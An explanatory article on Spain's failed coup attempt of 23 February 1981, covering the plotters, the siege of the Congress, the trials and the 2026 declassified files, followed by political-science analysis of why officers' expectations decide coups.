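# Spain's failed coup of 23 February 1981 and why coups need cooperation

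## What happened in Spain on 23 and 24 February 1981?

The coup attempt began on the evening of Monday 23 February 1981, when armed members of the Civil Guard, Spain's militarised police force, broke into the Congress of Deputies, the lower house of parliament. They interrupted a vote on a new prime minister and took hostages. In Valencia, on the east coast, a general declared a state of emergency and put tanks on the streets. By the middle of the next day the attempt had collapsed and the hostages were free. Nobody was killed. Spaniards call the episode 23-F, after its date.

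A coup is an abrupt, illegal seizure of state power by people inside the state, usually soldiers. Armies can also meddle in politics without going that far. The political scientist Samuel Finer distinguished four levels of military intervention, from lawful persuasion through threats and the replacement of one civilian government by another to outright military rule. The historian Roberto Muñoz Bolaños uses that scale in *Militares y civiles* to trace what Spanish officers did as the dictatorship ended. In his account, they lobbied until mid-1976, then made threats, and from 1977 some of them plotted to bring the government down.

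### The army after Franco

General Francisco Franco, who had ruled Spain since winning the civil war of 1936–39, died on 20 November 1975. King Juan Carlos, whom he had named as his successor in 1969, became head of state. In July 1976 the king made Adolfo Suárez, an official of Franco's regime, prime minister, and Suárez dismantled the regime using its own procedures. Franco's parliament voted by 425 to 59 to replace itself with an elected one. Spaniards elected the new parliament in June 1977 and approved a democratic constitution in December 1978.

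Nobody purged the army, and an amnesty law of October 1977 covered the dictatorship's servants as well as its opponents, so men who had fought for Franco still held senior commands in 1981. Most of them stayed obedient largely because of the king, who was Franco's own choice and their commander-in-chief. The historian Charles Powell (2019) points out in *The 1981 coup d'état and trial in Spain* that an armed revolt against reforms the king had approved would have been treason to Franco's legacy. The constitution left some room for confusion about who controlled the armed forces, because one article gave the king supreme command and another put the government in charge of military administration and defence.

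Many officers still had grievances. In September 1976 Suárez had promised the top commanders that he would not legalise the Communist Party, but he legalised it on 9 April 1977. The navy minister resigned two days later. Muñoz Bolaños thinks the trust between army and government never recovered. ETA, the armed Basque separatist group, killed 64 people in 1978, 84 in 1979 and 93 in 1980. It targeted soldiers and police in particular, hoping to provoke a military reaction. ETA and smaller far-left groups killed about 300 men in uniform between the 1977 election and the coup. Catalonia and the Basque Country gained self-government in 1979, which many officers saw as the start of Spain's breakup.

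By 1980 Suárez was also losing his party's support during an economic slump. He gave the king his resignation on 27 January 1981 and announced it on the 29th.

The army divided the country into numbered military regions, each under a captain general who commanded the troops there. Madrid was the first region, Seville the second, Valencia the third, Barcelona the fourth and Zaragoza the fifth. Captains general also had judicial power. In 1978 a Civil Guard general shouted at General Manuel Gutiérrez Mellado, Suárez's defence minister, that the constitution was "a great lie". Military judges convened by Jaime Milans del Bosch, the captain general of Valencia, acquitted the Civil Guard general of insulting a superior.

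### Three plotters and two plans

Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero of the Civil Guard had served for years in the Basque Country and believed that democracy would destroy Spain. In 1978 he and a police captain, Ricardo Sáenz de Ynestrillas, had already plotted to end it by capturing the entire cabinet at its Friday meeting on 17 November, while the king was in Mexico. The plot became known as Operation Galaxia, after the Madrid café where the conspirators met. According to Muñoz Bolaños's reconstruction from the court file, Tejero thought the armed forces lacked the unity and the undisputed leader that a conventional coup would need, so he planned to strike one spectacular blow and counted on the other garrisons to follow one after another.

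A major who had attended the meetings told his superior officer, and the authorities arrested both ringleaders. In May 1980 a court martial sentenced Tejero to seven months and a day, which he had already served while awaiting trial, and he kept his rank. The judges wrote that the accused had acted out of love for Spain. Powell argues that this leniency emboldened the plotters, and Tejero's record supports this.

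Milans del Bosch had the prestige that Tejero lacked. He had once commanded the Brunete Armoured Division, the army's best-equipped unit, based near Madrid. The government had passed him over for promotion in favour of a less senior general whom Gutiérrez Mellado fully trusted, which caused serious tension between Milans and Gutiérrez Mellado. Milans was ultraconservative and a devout monarchist. At his trial he said he had favoured occupying the Congress because he thought the king supported it, according to *Tejero, Milans and Armada, the coup plotters confronted in the 23-F trial* (Moldes, 2026).

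He thought so because of General Alfonso Armada, who had run the royal household until Suárez removed him in 1977 and still saw the king often. Armada wanted to be prime minister. Since the autumn of 1979, a circle of conservative businessmen, journalists and politicians had been promoting him as head of a cabinet drawn from every party except the regional nationalists. The cabinet was meant to cut back the powers of the regions, end terrorism and deal with the economy. Armada first hoped to take office through a vote of no confidence. Suárez's resignation left no prime minister to vote out, so the remaining plan was for some emergency to push the deputies into choosing Armada.

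Tejero was to create the emergency, but he and Armada wanted different governments. Tejero expected the army to take over, while Armada was planning a cabinet that included Socialists and Communists. The leaflet that Tejero and his men meant to hand out that day called for "a true democracy without separatist autonomies".

The plotters combined these aims at a few meetings. Armada met Milans in Valencia in November 1980 (historians give either the 16th or the 17th) and again on 10 January 1981, and let him believe that the king backed the scheme. On 18 January Milans gathered the conspirators in Madrid. They gave Armada a month to gain office peacefully. If he failed, Tejero would seize the Congress, Milans would take control of Valencia, and General Luis Torres Rojas would lead the Brunete division into Madrid. Torres Rojas had commanded that division until the government discovered his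 earlier plot and quietly posted him to La Coruña, in the far north-west.

Milans was also to persuade the other captains general to occupy their own regions. Armada would go to the king and then to the Congress, where the deputies would vote him into office. Tejero would then fly into exile, though nobody had told him this or what sort of government he was helping to install.

Much of this rests on the testimony of the plotters, who contradicted one another. Tejero said that Armada personally ordered him to take the Congress at a meeting on 21 February, but Armada denied that they had met. The Spanish government released 153 secret documents in February 2026 (La Moncloa, *The Government of Spain declassifies documentation on the attempted coup d'état*, 2026), but they have not resolved the matter. According to the newspaper Ara's *The documents of 23-F shore up the official version of the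 coup*, they contain practically nothing about the conspiracy before the coup, and the little they do contain was already public.

### The seizure of the Congress

Leopoldo Calvo-Sotelo, the candidate to succeed Suárez, had fallen short of a majority in a first vote on 20 February. The second vote started at 6 p.m. on the 23rd, and Tejero's men arrived at 6:22 or 6:23. Powell counts about 320 guards, about half of whom went into the chamber, while Ara's *Everyone freeze!* (2026) reports that about 200 stormed in. Part of the difference may come from whether the count includes the men who stayed outside.

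The police on duty barely resisted because they did not understand what was happening. One inspector heard gunfire inside the building and thought terrorists had got in. When civil guards with submachine guns came through his door, he took them for the rescue party and showed them where to stand. They asked him, "How many are there?", and then another guard told him that this was a coup.

That story comes from the security service's report, which went into the trial file along with an account of the night by the four secretaries of the Congress. *Tejero afirmó* (1981), an article in the newspaper ABC, reported the substance of both that summer.

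Inside the chamber Tejero shouted that he came in the name of the king. Gutiérrez Mellado, the 68-year-old deputy prime minister, got up and ordered the intruders to leave, and several guards manhandled him. Tejero fired into the ceiling, and his men followed with bursts from their submachine guns. Nearly everyone dropped to the floor, but Suárez, Gutiérrez Mellado and the Communist leader, Santiago Carrillo, did not. Flying cartridge cases, glass and plaster hurt three guests. Eight deputies needed medical attention before the occupation ended, and five of them went to hospital.

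A Civil Guard captain then took the rostrum and told the deputies to wait for the competent authority, "military, of course", who would decide what happened next. He guessed the wait would last 15 minutes, perhaps half an hour, but nobody came.

In Valencia, Milans had been waiting for Tejero's telephone call. At 6:45 he issued a proclamation in which he said there was a vacuum of power in Madrid and that he would keep order in his region until the king sent instructions. He placed public employees under military discipline, imposed a curfew and banned all political and trade-union activity. Some 2,000 troops (1,800 by other counts) moved into the city with about fifty vehicles. Tanks took up positions by the main public buildings, and at the trial his right-hand man said in their defence that the tanks had stopped at the traffic lights.

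At 7:35 Suárez stood in the chamber and demanded to speak to whoever was in command. The guards yelled at him to sit down. Soon afterwards Tejero came in and announced that Milans sent them all an embrace and had ordered a general mobilisation. The guards took Suárez, Gutiérrez Mellado, Carrillo, the defence minister and the two leading Socialists out of the chamber and held them elsewhere in the building. Some of the deputies left behind assumed they were going to be shot.

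The most dangerous moment may have come when two deputies told the guards they were worried about a power cut. Tejero responded by telling the men at the doors to open fire if the lights failed and anyone brushed against them. He had chairs piled in the middle of the room, ready to burn for light, and an officer slit the upholstery to get at the stuffing. Deputies shouted that the whole place was made of wood. The speaker, Landelino Lavilla, talked the officer out of it, and half an hour later an usher brought candles.

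At 10:30 Tejero told his guards that the second, third, fourth and fifth military regions had accepted Milans as head of the government. In fact only Milans's region had rebelled, and the Brunete division had not marched on Madrid.

### The surrender

Armada reached the Congress at about 12:30 a.m. according to Powell, or 12:45 according to Muñoz Bolaños. He offered Tejero a flight abroad and showed him the list of ministers he meant to propose to the deputies. Tejero called it a botched job and would not let him into the chamber. During the occupation, the king condemned the coup on television, at 1:15 a.m. according to Powell or 1:45 according to Ara. Milans called off his troops before dawn. But one officer of the Brunete division, Major Ricardo Pardo Zancada, drove to the Congress with a column of military police jeeps to join Tejero.

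Around eight in the morning ushers carried in milk, ham and cheese, and deputies called out that they would have breakfast at home. At 8:50 the conservative leader, Manuel Fraga, walked to the centre of the chamber, opened his jacket and told the guards to shoot him. About forty more armed men came in, but nobody fired. By then some of the guards were already giving up and climbing out of a window.

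Pardo Zancada surrendered at nine, after securing immunity for his subordinates. Tejero negotiated similar terms for the lower ranks and insisted that Armada come back to receive the surrender. The last hostages left at about 12:15, nearly 18 hours after the assault. Fraga refused to leave until he had asked the speaker, on a point of order, to adjourn the sitting properly. Calvo-Sotelo won his vote the next day.

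The Civil Guard's headquarters quickly distanced itself from the assailants. In a statement that ABC printed as *«Ninguna unidad orgánica participó al completo en los hechos»*, it described them as fragments of three units and stressed that the cordon around the building had also been made up of civil guards. Headquarters had the corps's reputation to protect, and it openly aimed to quash rumours about the force as a whole.

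### The trial

Several hundred men had taken part, but only 33 stood trial. All were military men except Juan García Carrés, a veteran of Franco's official trade unions. The prosecution accused him of finding the buses that carried Tejero's guards. The Supreme Council of Military Justice heard the case from 19 February to 24 May 1982. The general who first presided had fought in Franco's uprising as a cadet and was friendly with both Armada and Milans. He stepped down after several weeks because of illness. Most of the senior defendants claimed that the king had been behind the coup, while the junior ones said they had obeyed orders.

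On 3 June 1982, the court sentenced Milans and Tejero to the maximum of 30 years for military rebellion. It then asked the government to reduce both terms to 20 years, but both men refused the reduction, as Ya's *Milans y Tejero renuncian a la conmutación de sus condenas* (1982) reported. Armada was convicted only as a conspirator and got six years. Pardo Zancada and Torres Rojas also got six years. Eleven defendants went free.

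Many Spaniards were indignant, and Calvo-Sotelo's government appealed. It could do so only because a reform of November 1980 had allowed the civilian Supreme Court to review the military court's judgments. A press summary, *No hubo en ningún caso mera conspiración, sino rebelión consumada* (1982), reports the prosecutor's argument that people who agree to commit a crime together are all perpetrators, however small the part each of them plays. The prosecutor was directly challenging Armada's six-year sentence.

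On 22 April 1983 the Supreme Court annulled the military judgment and passed its own sentences.

| Defendant | Military court, 1982 | Supreme Court, 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Tejero | 30 years | 30 years |
| Milans del Bosch | 30 years | 30 years |
| Armada | 6 years | 30 years |
| Torres Rojas | 6 years | 12 years |
| Pardo Zancada | 6 years | 12 years |

Eight civil guards whom the military court had acquitted now received sentences of a year or two each, which brought convictions to 30 out of 33 defendants. The government still treats that judgment as final, and cited it in BOE's *Orden PJC/125/2026, de 24 de febrero* (2026), the order that opened the files. Despite the convictions, 20 of the 32 military defendants could continue their careers, by Powell's count. Armada received a pardon on health grounds in 1988. Milans left prison in 1990 and Tejero in 1996. Tejero's family announced his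 death, at 93, on 25 February 2026, the day the government put the 23-F documents online.

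## Why did the coup collapse?

By seven in the evening of 23 February the plotters held the Congress and were taking over Valencia. They still needed the king, the army staff in Madrid, the Brunete armoured division and the ten other captains general. The coup failed inside the army, and civilians had little part in the outcome. Most people stayed at home by the radio, and left-wing parties and unions told their members to do nothing. About three million people demonstrated for democracy on 27 February, by Powell's count, but the danger had passed by then.

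### The palace and the Brunete division

Armada's plan required him to be with the king. Tejero testified that Armada had called the king changeable and had promised to be at the Zarzuela Palace, the royal residence outside Madrid, from six o'clock to keep hold of him. The courts did not accept that conversation as proven, but the Supreme Court found that Armada was supposed to go to the palace and press the king to accept what had happened. The historian Pinilla García quotes both the testimony and the judgment in *El desenlace del 23-F a través de la teoría de juegos* (2025).

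Armada never got into the palace, partly because of a telephone call from the Brunete division. Its commander, General Juste, had units preparing to advance on Madrid because Torres Rojas had arrived from La Coruña and said that the king fully supported the uprising. Juste grew suspicious, rang the palace and asked for Armada. The king's staff told him that Armada was not there and was not expected. Juste stood his units down, and the staff now knew that Armada was involved. When Armada rang to offer his help at the palace, the king told him to stay at army headquarters, where he had just become deputy chief of staff.

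Some Brunete soldiers had already occupied the state television headquarters, and they stayed until well after nine. But no tanks appeared in the capital. Pinilla García thinks this mattered far beyond Madrid, because the plotters were counting on the other regions to follow the division's example. Without that example, the captains general waited for the king's orders.

With the cabinet held hostage, the king had the ministries' second-ranking officials form a stand-in government under Francisco Laína, the director of state security. He told the joint chiefs of staff to stay in session and check the chain of command. General José Gabeiras, the army chief of staff, ordered the captains general to keep their troops in barracks. The king and his secretary, General Sabino Fernández Campo, who had succeeded Armada in that post, spent the evening on the telephone.

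### The captains general

That night Guillermo Quintana Lacaci, the captain general of Madrid, made a handwritten note of where each of his colleagues stood. Muñoz Bolaños's *La V Región Militar durante el golpe de Estado del 23-F* reproduces it. *The Process from Authoritarianism to Democracy in Spain*, by the political scientist Olmeda (2003), gives a different tally for the king's first round of calls.

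| Command | Captain general | Quintana Lacaci's note | Tally after the first calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, Madrid | Quintana Lacaci | Loyal to the king | Against the coup |
| II, Seville | Merry Gordon | Waiting for the others so as to join them | For |
| III, Valencia | Milans del Bosch | In revolt | For |
| IV, Barcelona | Pascual Galmés | Law-abiding at heart, but would follow the fifth region | Against |
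| V, Zaragoza | Elícegui | Kept ringing to ask what Quintana Lacaci would do | Doubtful |
| VI, Burgos | Polanco | Completely loyal | Against |
| VII, Valladolid | Campano | Many doubts | For |
| VIII, La Coruña | Fernández Posse | Law-abiding at heart, but would follow the sixth region | For |
| IX, Granada | Delgado | Completely loyal | Against |
| Balearic Islands | De la Torre | Waiting to see, would join Milans | Against |
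| Canary Islands | González del Yerro | Doubtful, then loyal | Against |

According to the note, only Quintana Lacaci, Polanco and Delgado refused from the start. Apart from Milans, the other seven were doubtful or waiting, and several were waiting for one another. The note is one loyal general's impression of his colleagues, but he wrote it that night and had spoken to some of them. It also records what each man's position depended on.

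Generals could side with the king for personal reasons. González del Yerro, in the Canaries, did so after learning that Milans was leading the revolt and that Armada wanted to be prime minister. He asked Quintana Lacaci why it should be Armada and not some other general, and Quintana Lacaci thought González del Yerro meant himself. Milans remembered González del Yerro more favourably, as the only colleague who told him from the start that the coup was an outrage.

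Zaragoza came closest to following Valencia. Antonio Elícegui, its captain general, had told his officers in October 1980 that soldiers might soon have to step forward again, according to a former subordinate. More than a hundred Brunete tanks and 18 self-propelled guns were in his region for exercises. When Milans phoned to announce his proclamation, Elícegui said he needed to find out more first.

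The king rang Elícegui at about eight. By Elícegui's account, the king said that people were using his name falsely and that he had authorised nobody to do anything. He told Elícegui to take orders only from the joint chiefs, and to ring him if he doubted any of them. Gabeiras's order to stay in barracks arrived at about nine. Brunete troops left their barracks anyway at 9:05, but were back by about 9:30. Elícegui told his colleague in Barcelona that the men had no ammunition and that nothing was going on. Armada later recalled Elícegui telling him that he would do nothing, but that leaving Milans on his own was a rotten thing to do.

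Muñoz Bolaños concludes that Elícegui wanted to join but held back because the generals had no agreed position. Moving alone might have set one part of the army against another, as in 1936. Muñoz Bolaños's best evidence that the king's call did not settle matters at once is the troop movement an hour later. But that evidence depends on Elícegui's own account of when the call came, and he also testified that the king rang him personally "for the first time" at nine the next morning. He had good reason to make his role look better. The government never put him on trial, but it retired him that September.

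Powell reads the same telephone calls differently. Few captains general rang the palace unprompted to offer their loyalty, but in his account all of them promised obedience once the king said he did not support the coup.

### Armada's offer and Tejero's answer

By late evening the two sides were deadlocked. Tejero would take orders only from Milans or Armada, and the palace feared a massacre in the chamber. Armada kept proposing to end the standoff by becoming prime minister himself. Fernández Campo doubted that the deputies would elect him. Armada assured him they would, and seemed untroubled that a vote taken at gunpoint would have no legal force.

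At about 11:45 Fernández Campo let Armada go. Fernández Campo later recalled telling him to offer himself "as prime minister or whatever" if he thought it would free the hostages, but on his own account and without using the king's name. Pinilla García calls this tacit royal backing. Fernández Campo described it as a gamble by frightened men, which is equally possible. It is still unclear who made the decision. Ara has reported testimony in which Fernández Campo said that the idea had not come from him and that he always acted on the king's orders.

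Armada's offer was more plausible than it sounds. Santiago Carrillo, the Communist leader, had called for a broader government from the rostrum on 20 February. The Socialist leader, Felipe González, and the conservative Manuel Fraga had each told the king that they would join a caretaker coalition if necessary. Powell thinks Armada could have been very dangerous if he had managed to address the deputies.

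Tejero stopped Armada because his list of ministers included Socialists and Communists, and Tejero said he had not stormed the Congress for that. Armada suggested that the king could confirm his mission by telephone. Tejero rang Milans instead, and became angrier when Milans urged him to accept. He then ordered Armada out of the building.

Milans had helped to cause this quarrel. When he gathered the conspirators on 18 January, he told them that Armada had a plan but said nothing definite about the government it would produce. Pinilla García argues that Milans was deliberately vague because he could not otherwise have held the hardliners together. Armada also gave conflicting assurances, telling politicians that his government would respect the constitution and Milans that it would survive only as a façade. Each of them could support the plan until Armada had to read out the names in his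 government.

Pinilla García also tries to put numbers on the effect of Tejero's refusal. He takes three parties: the hardliners, Armada, and the constitutional politicians, with whom he groups the king. He then asks what each wanted on four questions, namely a cabinet from the governing party alone, a cross-party cabinet, the king's survival and the constitution's. A possible outcome earns a point for every answer that matches a party's position or that the party has left open. It then loses the average difference between the three parties' scores:

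consensus = total matches − average difference between the parties

Armada's government began with 10.3 points out of 12, the highest of five outcomes. After Tejero's refusal it had 9, slightly less than a military junta under the king. Calvo-Sotelo's government, the actual outcome, scored about 6.7, among the lowest. Pinilla García says that the method shows tendencies and does not predict. He also based all the inputs on his own reading of events, so the figures illustrate his argument but do not test it.

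### The broadcast, and why Milans held out

Most of the army had made its choice before the king appeared on television. The Brunete division had stood down in the early evening, and the column in Zaragoza had turned back by 9:30 p.m. Ara's *What do the 23-F papers leave unresolved?* describes an hour-by-hour account from the newly released files, in which the palace sent all the captains general a written instruction at 10:35 p.m. to maintain the constitutional order. Armada had failed by about 1:10 a.m., a few minutes before the king spoke.

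The delay in broadcasting the king's message has fed suspicion ever since. In Powell's chronology, the soldiers at the television headquarters caused the delay. A camera crew did not reach the palace until 11:35, and the king recorded his message shortly after midnight, before anyone there knew how Armada had fared. Pinilla García writes that the king recorded it at 10:30 and then held it back. This account relies on a later book by Muñoz Bolaños, who reasons that Tejero would never have let Armada in after hearing the king condemn the coup.

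The two chronologies cannot both be right, because nobody could have filmed the message at 10:30 if the crew arrived an hour later. Powell's version explains the wait until midnight well, but the hour after that less well. Even on his timing, the king could still have changed his mind while nobody had seen the recording. The 10:35 order is better evidence that he had already committed himself, although the document recording it is unsigned.

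In his broadcast, the king told every soldier, including the guards in the Congress, that he opposed the coup. The generals had already been hearing this one by one. The broadcast also ended any hope of a government under Armada with the king's approval. Milans still kept his troops on the streets for a few more hours.

Milans had reasons to wait. He had taken Armada's instructions for the king's orders, and Muñoz Bolaños points out that nobody in Madrid disowned him during the first three hours, while his men were already patrolling Valencia. He had also agreed to support Armada as prime minister, so until one in the morning he could still hope to end up on the winning side. The king spoke to him three times and finally sent a telex stating that any coup was against the king, who would neither abdicate nor leave Spain. The telex also contained the words "after this message, I cannot turn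 back", which Powell takes as a warning that Milans would bear the blame for whatever followed. At the trial, these words were used as supposed proof that the king had been wavering.

At 4 a.m. the king told him, "This must end once and for all," according to the released files, as reported in Catalan News' *Declassified documents reveal that 6 intelligence agents were involved in 1981 coup* (2026). By 4:30 Laína was telling Elícegui that Milans had withdrawn his troops. At six Milans issued a statement saying he had meant to serve Spain under the king's supreme command.

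### What the 2026 files add

The 153 documents that the government published online on 25 February 2026 mostly support the version in which the king stopped the coup. They confirm that he ordered his staff to keep Armada away from the palace, according to Spain in English (2026). In one unsigned paper, the plotters list their mistakes, the first being that they had left "the Bourbon" free and treated him as a gentleman. Some of them had wanted to kill the king if he would not join the new regime, according to Ara's *The documents from February 23rd support the official version of the coup* (2026). This counts against the theory that he was in on the plan, since the plotters regretted leaving him free. But they wrote the paper after their defeat, when they had good reason to be bitter.

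The files are more damaging to the intelligence service, then called CESID. Its internal report found that at least six of its officers had known of the coup in advance or planned support for it. The courts convicted only one, Captain Vicente Gómez Iglesias, who was sentenced to six years and pardoned in 1984. Major José Luis Cortina was tried and acquitted, though the report names him as the man behind the attempt to hide the support. CESID dismissed the other four, who were never prosecuted.

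Cortina matters because Tejero said Cortina had arranged the disputed meeting with Armada on 21 February. Pinilla García notes that the flat where Tejero said they met belonged to a business associate of Cortina's. The CESID report makes Tejero's story more believable but does not prove that Armada was there.

An unsigned plan for a second coup, on 24 June 1981, named González del Yerro as its leader. The plan does not show that he had agreed to lead it, but it fits Quintana Lacaci's remark about his ambitions.

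The files contain no transcript of the king's conversations with the captains general and no details of some calls between Laína and the palace, so historians still depend on the accounts of those who took part. In a book of interviews in the 1990s, the king said he had had no reason to doubt the captains general. In his recent memoirs, however, he says that half of them favoured joining the coup but would not go against him. The later account is much closer to Quintana Lacaci's note.

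*Spain releases secret 1981 coup documents after 45 years* (Artiles Garcia and Iniguez De Onzono, 2026) reports that the release is about a quarter of the documentation located so far, while La Moncloa quotes the government's spokeswoman as promising "all the information found to date". The two statements may be compatible, because the government can open only the executive's own archives. The full court file remains closed.

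### What the king had known beforehand

The king knew that Armada wanted a cross-party government. In October 1980 Armada sent the palace a report proposing that parliament vote Suárez out and replace him with a neutral figure, perhaps a historian, a professor or a general. Fernández Campo, who received it for the king, later said that Armada wanted the job himself. The king nevertheless asked for Armada's transfer to Madrid, against Suárez's strong objections, and the appointment became public on 3 February. Pinilla García sees two possible motives but finds no evidence to decide between them. The king may have wanted Armada nearby so he could make him prime minister, or the transfer may have been consolation for not giving him the job.

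The king and Armada kept meeting. They talked privately at the ski resort of Baqueira 17 days before the coup, according to Diari Catalunya's *Declassified 23F documents reveal split*. They met again on 13 February. Armada asked the royal household for permission to tell the court what they had said on the 13th, but did not get it. Many people concluded that the king had something to hide.

Muñoz Bolaños writes that after the seizure of the Congress the joint chiefs drafted a notice taking power themselves, and that the king favoured it. Fernández Campo, the king's secretary, then explained to him that it would make the armed forces look like the masters of the country. If this is right, Fernández Campo saved the king from a serious mistake in the first hours. But Muñoz Bolaños cites his own earlier book for this, and other historians interpret the night differently. Juan Francisco Fuentes,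 for example, rejects the idea that the king behaved ambiguously. A CESID note of February 1982 also records a suspicion that the king secretly met some of the main defendants before the trial to protect the Crown. Any such meetings would have taken place after the coup had failed.

Powell's best evidence in the king's defence comes from the weeks before the coup. Suárez's resignation gave the king a legal opportunity to put Armada forward, but he consulted the party leaders without mentioning a coalition under Armada, and on 13 February he refused to drop Calvo-Sotelo. Powell adds that if the king had wanted the coup to succeed, he could easily have told the captains general so. This is strong evidence about the night of 23 February, but weaker evidence about what the king had let Armada believe over the winter. The king seems to have listened to Armada for too long, which made it easy for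 Armada to claim royal support. Nobody has shown that the king knew Tejero would attack the Congress. When Suárez told him afterwards that he had misjudged Armada, the king replied that Suárez had been right and that Armada was a traitor.

### The king, the commanders or the planning

Olmeda blames much of the failure on bad planning. He argues that three different coups interfered with one another: Tejero's surprise attack, Milans's proclamation, which invited other garrisons to follow as in the nineteenth century, and Armada's soft takeover, modelled on Charles de Gaulle's return to power in France in 1958. Suárez's resignation may have rushed the plotters into acting before they had coordinated their plans. The planning was certainly poor. Juste could test the plotters' central claim with one call, and Tejero's gunfire ruined the bloodless emergency that Armada needed.

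Bad planning cannot fully explain the collapse, because several captains general were ready to overlook it if enough of their colleagues moved. Muñoz Bolaños is right that their hesitation kept the troops in barracks during the first hours, when the king had reached only some of the generals. But their hesitation does not explain why they eventually sided with the king. According to Quintana Lacaci's note, most of the waiting generals could have backed either side.

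The king's refusal to support the coup best explains why it collapsed. Olmeda observes that both sides acted in the king's name and that hardly anyone mentioned the constitution. Quintana Lacaci, one of the most dependable commanders that night, later told the defence minister that he had fought in the civil war and that Franco had ordered him to obey the king, his successor. He said he stopped the coup because the king told him to, and would have stormed the Cortes if the king had ordered that instead.

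## Why do officers' expectations decide coups?

Quintana Lacaci would have obeyed the king whatever his colleagues did, but most of the other captains general spent the evening trying to find out what everyone else was doing. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that officers in a coup usually side with whoever they expect to win, and that they judge who will win by guessing what other officers will do.

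### The officer's dilemma

An officer who hears that a coup has started must choose quickly, and he usually knows little about who is behind it. Naunihal Singh thinks such an officer mainly fears two things, a civil war or other fight in which soldiers kill men from their own army, and what happens to people who back the loser. In the Democracy Paradox interview *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), he said that officers sometimes admit they backed the side that was starting to win although they preferred the other. His example of the disaster they want to avoid was the Spanish Civil War, which began with a coup that neither succeeded nor collapsed.

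Both fears push an officer towards the side that most of the army will join. This makes a coup a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect the others to choose. Singh models it with a standard example called the battle of the sexes, in which a couple prefer different evenings out but each would rather give in than go out alone.

A coup can succeed because officers believe it will. The plotters have to persuade the army that nearly everyone has already joined and that resistance is pointless. Sutton (2016) notes, in a review also titled *Seizing Power*, that Singh calls this "making a fact". The government can use the same method by trying to make the plotters look isolated.

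Singh rejects two older views of coups. Edward Luttwak's *Coup d'État: A Practical Handbook* treats a coup as a battle won by the faster, stronger and better-organised side. Singh objects, as Orbach (2017) summarises in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, that both sides want to govern the country afterwards and so are reluctant to wreck it, and that the losers generally surrender or run. The other view treats a coup as a violent election in which officers choose the side they agree with, but most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with their choice. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are military coups based on popular opinion?* (2016), he also says he found no reason to believe that plotters hold back when the public is against them.

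### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how the argument works. Suppose that backing a failed coup costs an officer L, backing a successful one gains him G, and opposing a successful one costs him K. Opposing a coup that fails costs him nothing. If he puts the chance of success at p, then:

- joining is worth pG − (1 − p)L
- opposing is worth −pK
- he joins when p > L / (L + G + K)

With L = 10, G = 2 and K = 3, the threshold is 10/15, or two thirds. The officer needs to be fairly confident of success because joining a failed coup is much worse for him than missing out on a successful one. His political views can change these numbers. If he badly wants the coup to win, so that G is 10, the threshold falls to 10/23, or about 43 per cent, but he still will not join a coup that he thinks is doomed.

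Suppose ten commanders will each join a coup only if they think it has at least a two-thirds chance of success, and each puts the chance at one half. None of them joins, and the coup fails. But if a general announces on the radio that the whole army is with him, and this raises everyone's estimate to 70 per cent, all ten join and the coup succeeds, even if the general was lying.

Telephoning the ten commanders separately would probably do less than a broadcast. Each would hear the same claim, but he would not know whether the others had heard or believed it. If he thinks they are still at one half, he expects them to stay put, so he should too. After a broadcast, each commander knows that the others heard it and that they know he heard it. This is common knowledge, an idea that Singh takes from the political scientist Michael Chwe, according to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should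 read this first*.

Singh used the same reasoning to explain why social media was a poor tool for the Venezuelan opposition leader Juan Guaidó, who appealed to the army in 2019. In the interview excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn’t Good for Coups* (2019), Singh said that an officer who saw Guaidó's message could not tell how many others had seen it. Few officers were likely to follow the account, since military intelligence might punish them for following it. The soldiers behind Guaidó in his video were also too junior to prove that the army supported him.

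An officer can also do nothing. Suppose he loses 1 by waiting, whoever wins, because both sides will hold it against him a little. With the original numbers, he now opposes the coup when its chance of success is below one third, joins when it is above three quarters, and waits in between. A coup needs active participation from the people who seize buildings and move troops, but everyone else may only need to acquiesce. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, whose work on the subject draws on Singh, suggests that a tenth of an army could be enough if the rest don't resist.

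The example does not explain where the officers' first estimates come from. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) uses a model with the same kind of threshold, in which each person gets a slightly different private impression of how strong the regime is. Someone on the borderline between joining and staying out cannot tell whether he is more or less optimistic than his colleagues. When these impressions are nearly accurate, he should treat every level of support, from nobody to everybody, as equally likely. If the coup needs a share s of them to join, he therefore puts its chance of success at 1 − s. This is two thirds when s is one third, so with the numbers above, everyone joins a coup that needs less than a third of them and nobody joins one that needs more. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that laboratory experiments have given this kind of prediction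 only limited support.

### The evidence from other coups

Singh listed 471 coup attempts around the world between 1950 and 2000, of which 238 succeeded. He also drew on about 300 hours of interviews with participants and studied ten coups in Ghana between 1967 and 1981 and the failed Soviet coup of 1991. *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups* (Anderson, 2016) quotes Singh's rule for counting a coup as successful: the plotters must displace the government for at least a week and install a substantively different one.

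Singh divides plotters into a top group, usually generals, a middle group of majors to colonels, and a bottom group of captains and below, including enlisted men. The higher the plotters' rank, the more often their coup succeeds. The battle theory doesn't explain this well, because middle-ranking officers command the fighting units. Singh argues that generals can more easily make a coup look settled. They can call the other commanders to a meeting, announce that everyone has agreed, and see whether anyone dares to object.

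Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz later found a similar pattern in 477 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017 (*Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, 2021). Officers who belonged to the political elite succeeded 76.4 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for other officers. However, the study sorts plotters by political position, so a general without political power counts as an outsider. Its figures support Singh's general claim but are not success rates for his three ranks.

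Sutton points out that the link with rank may exist simply because senior officers control more force. The other main statistical evidence is that coups succeed more often where earlier ones have succeeded. Singh thinks past success makes officers expect more of it, but Beth Rabinowitz doubts this in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*. She argues that officers may blame earlier failures on the plotters' incompetence if a respected new leader emerges.

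Any success rate is also hard to interpret because plotters choose when to act. Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, argues that they move as soon as the odds justify the risk. If so, a success rate of about one half would reflect how much risk plotters accept and provide little evidence of how strong governments are.

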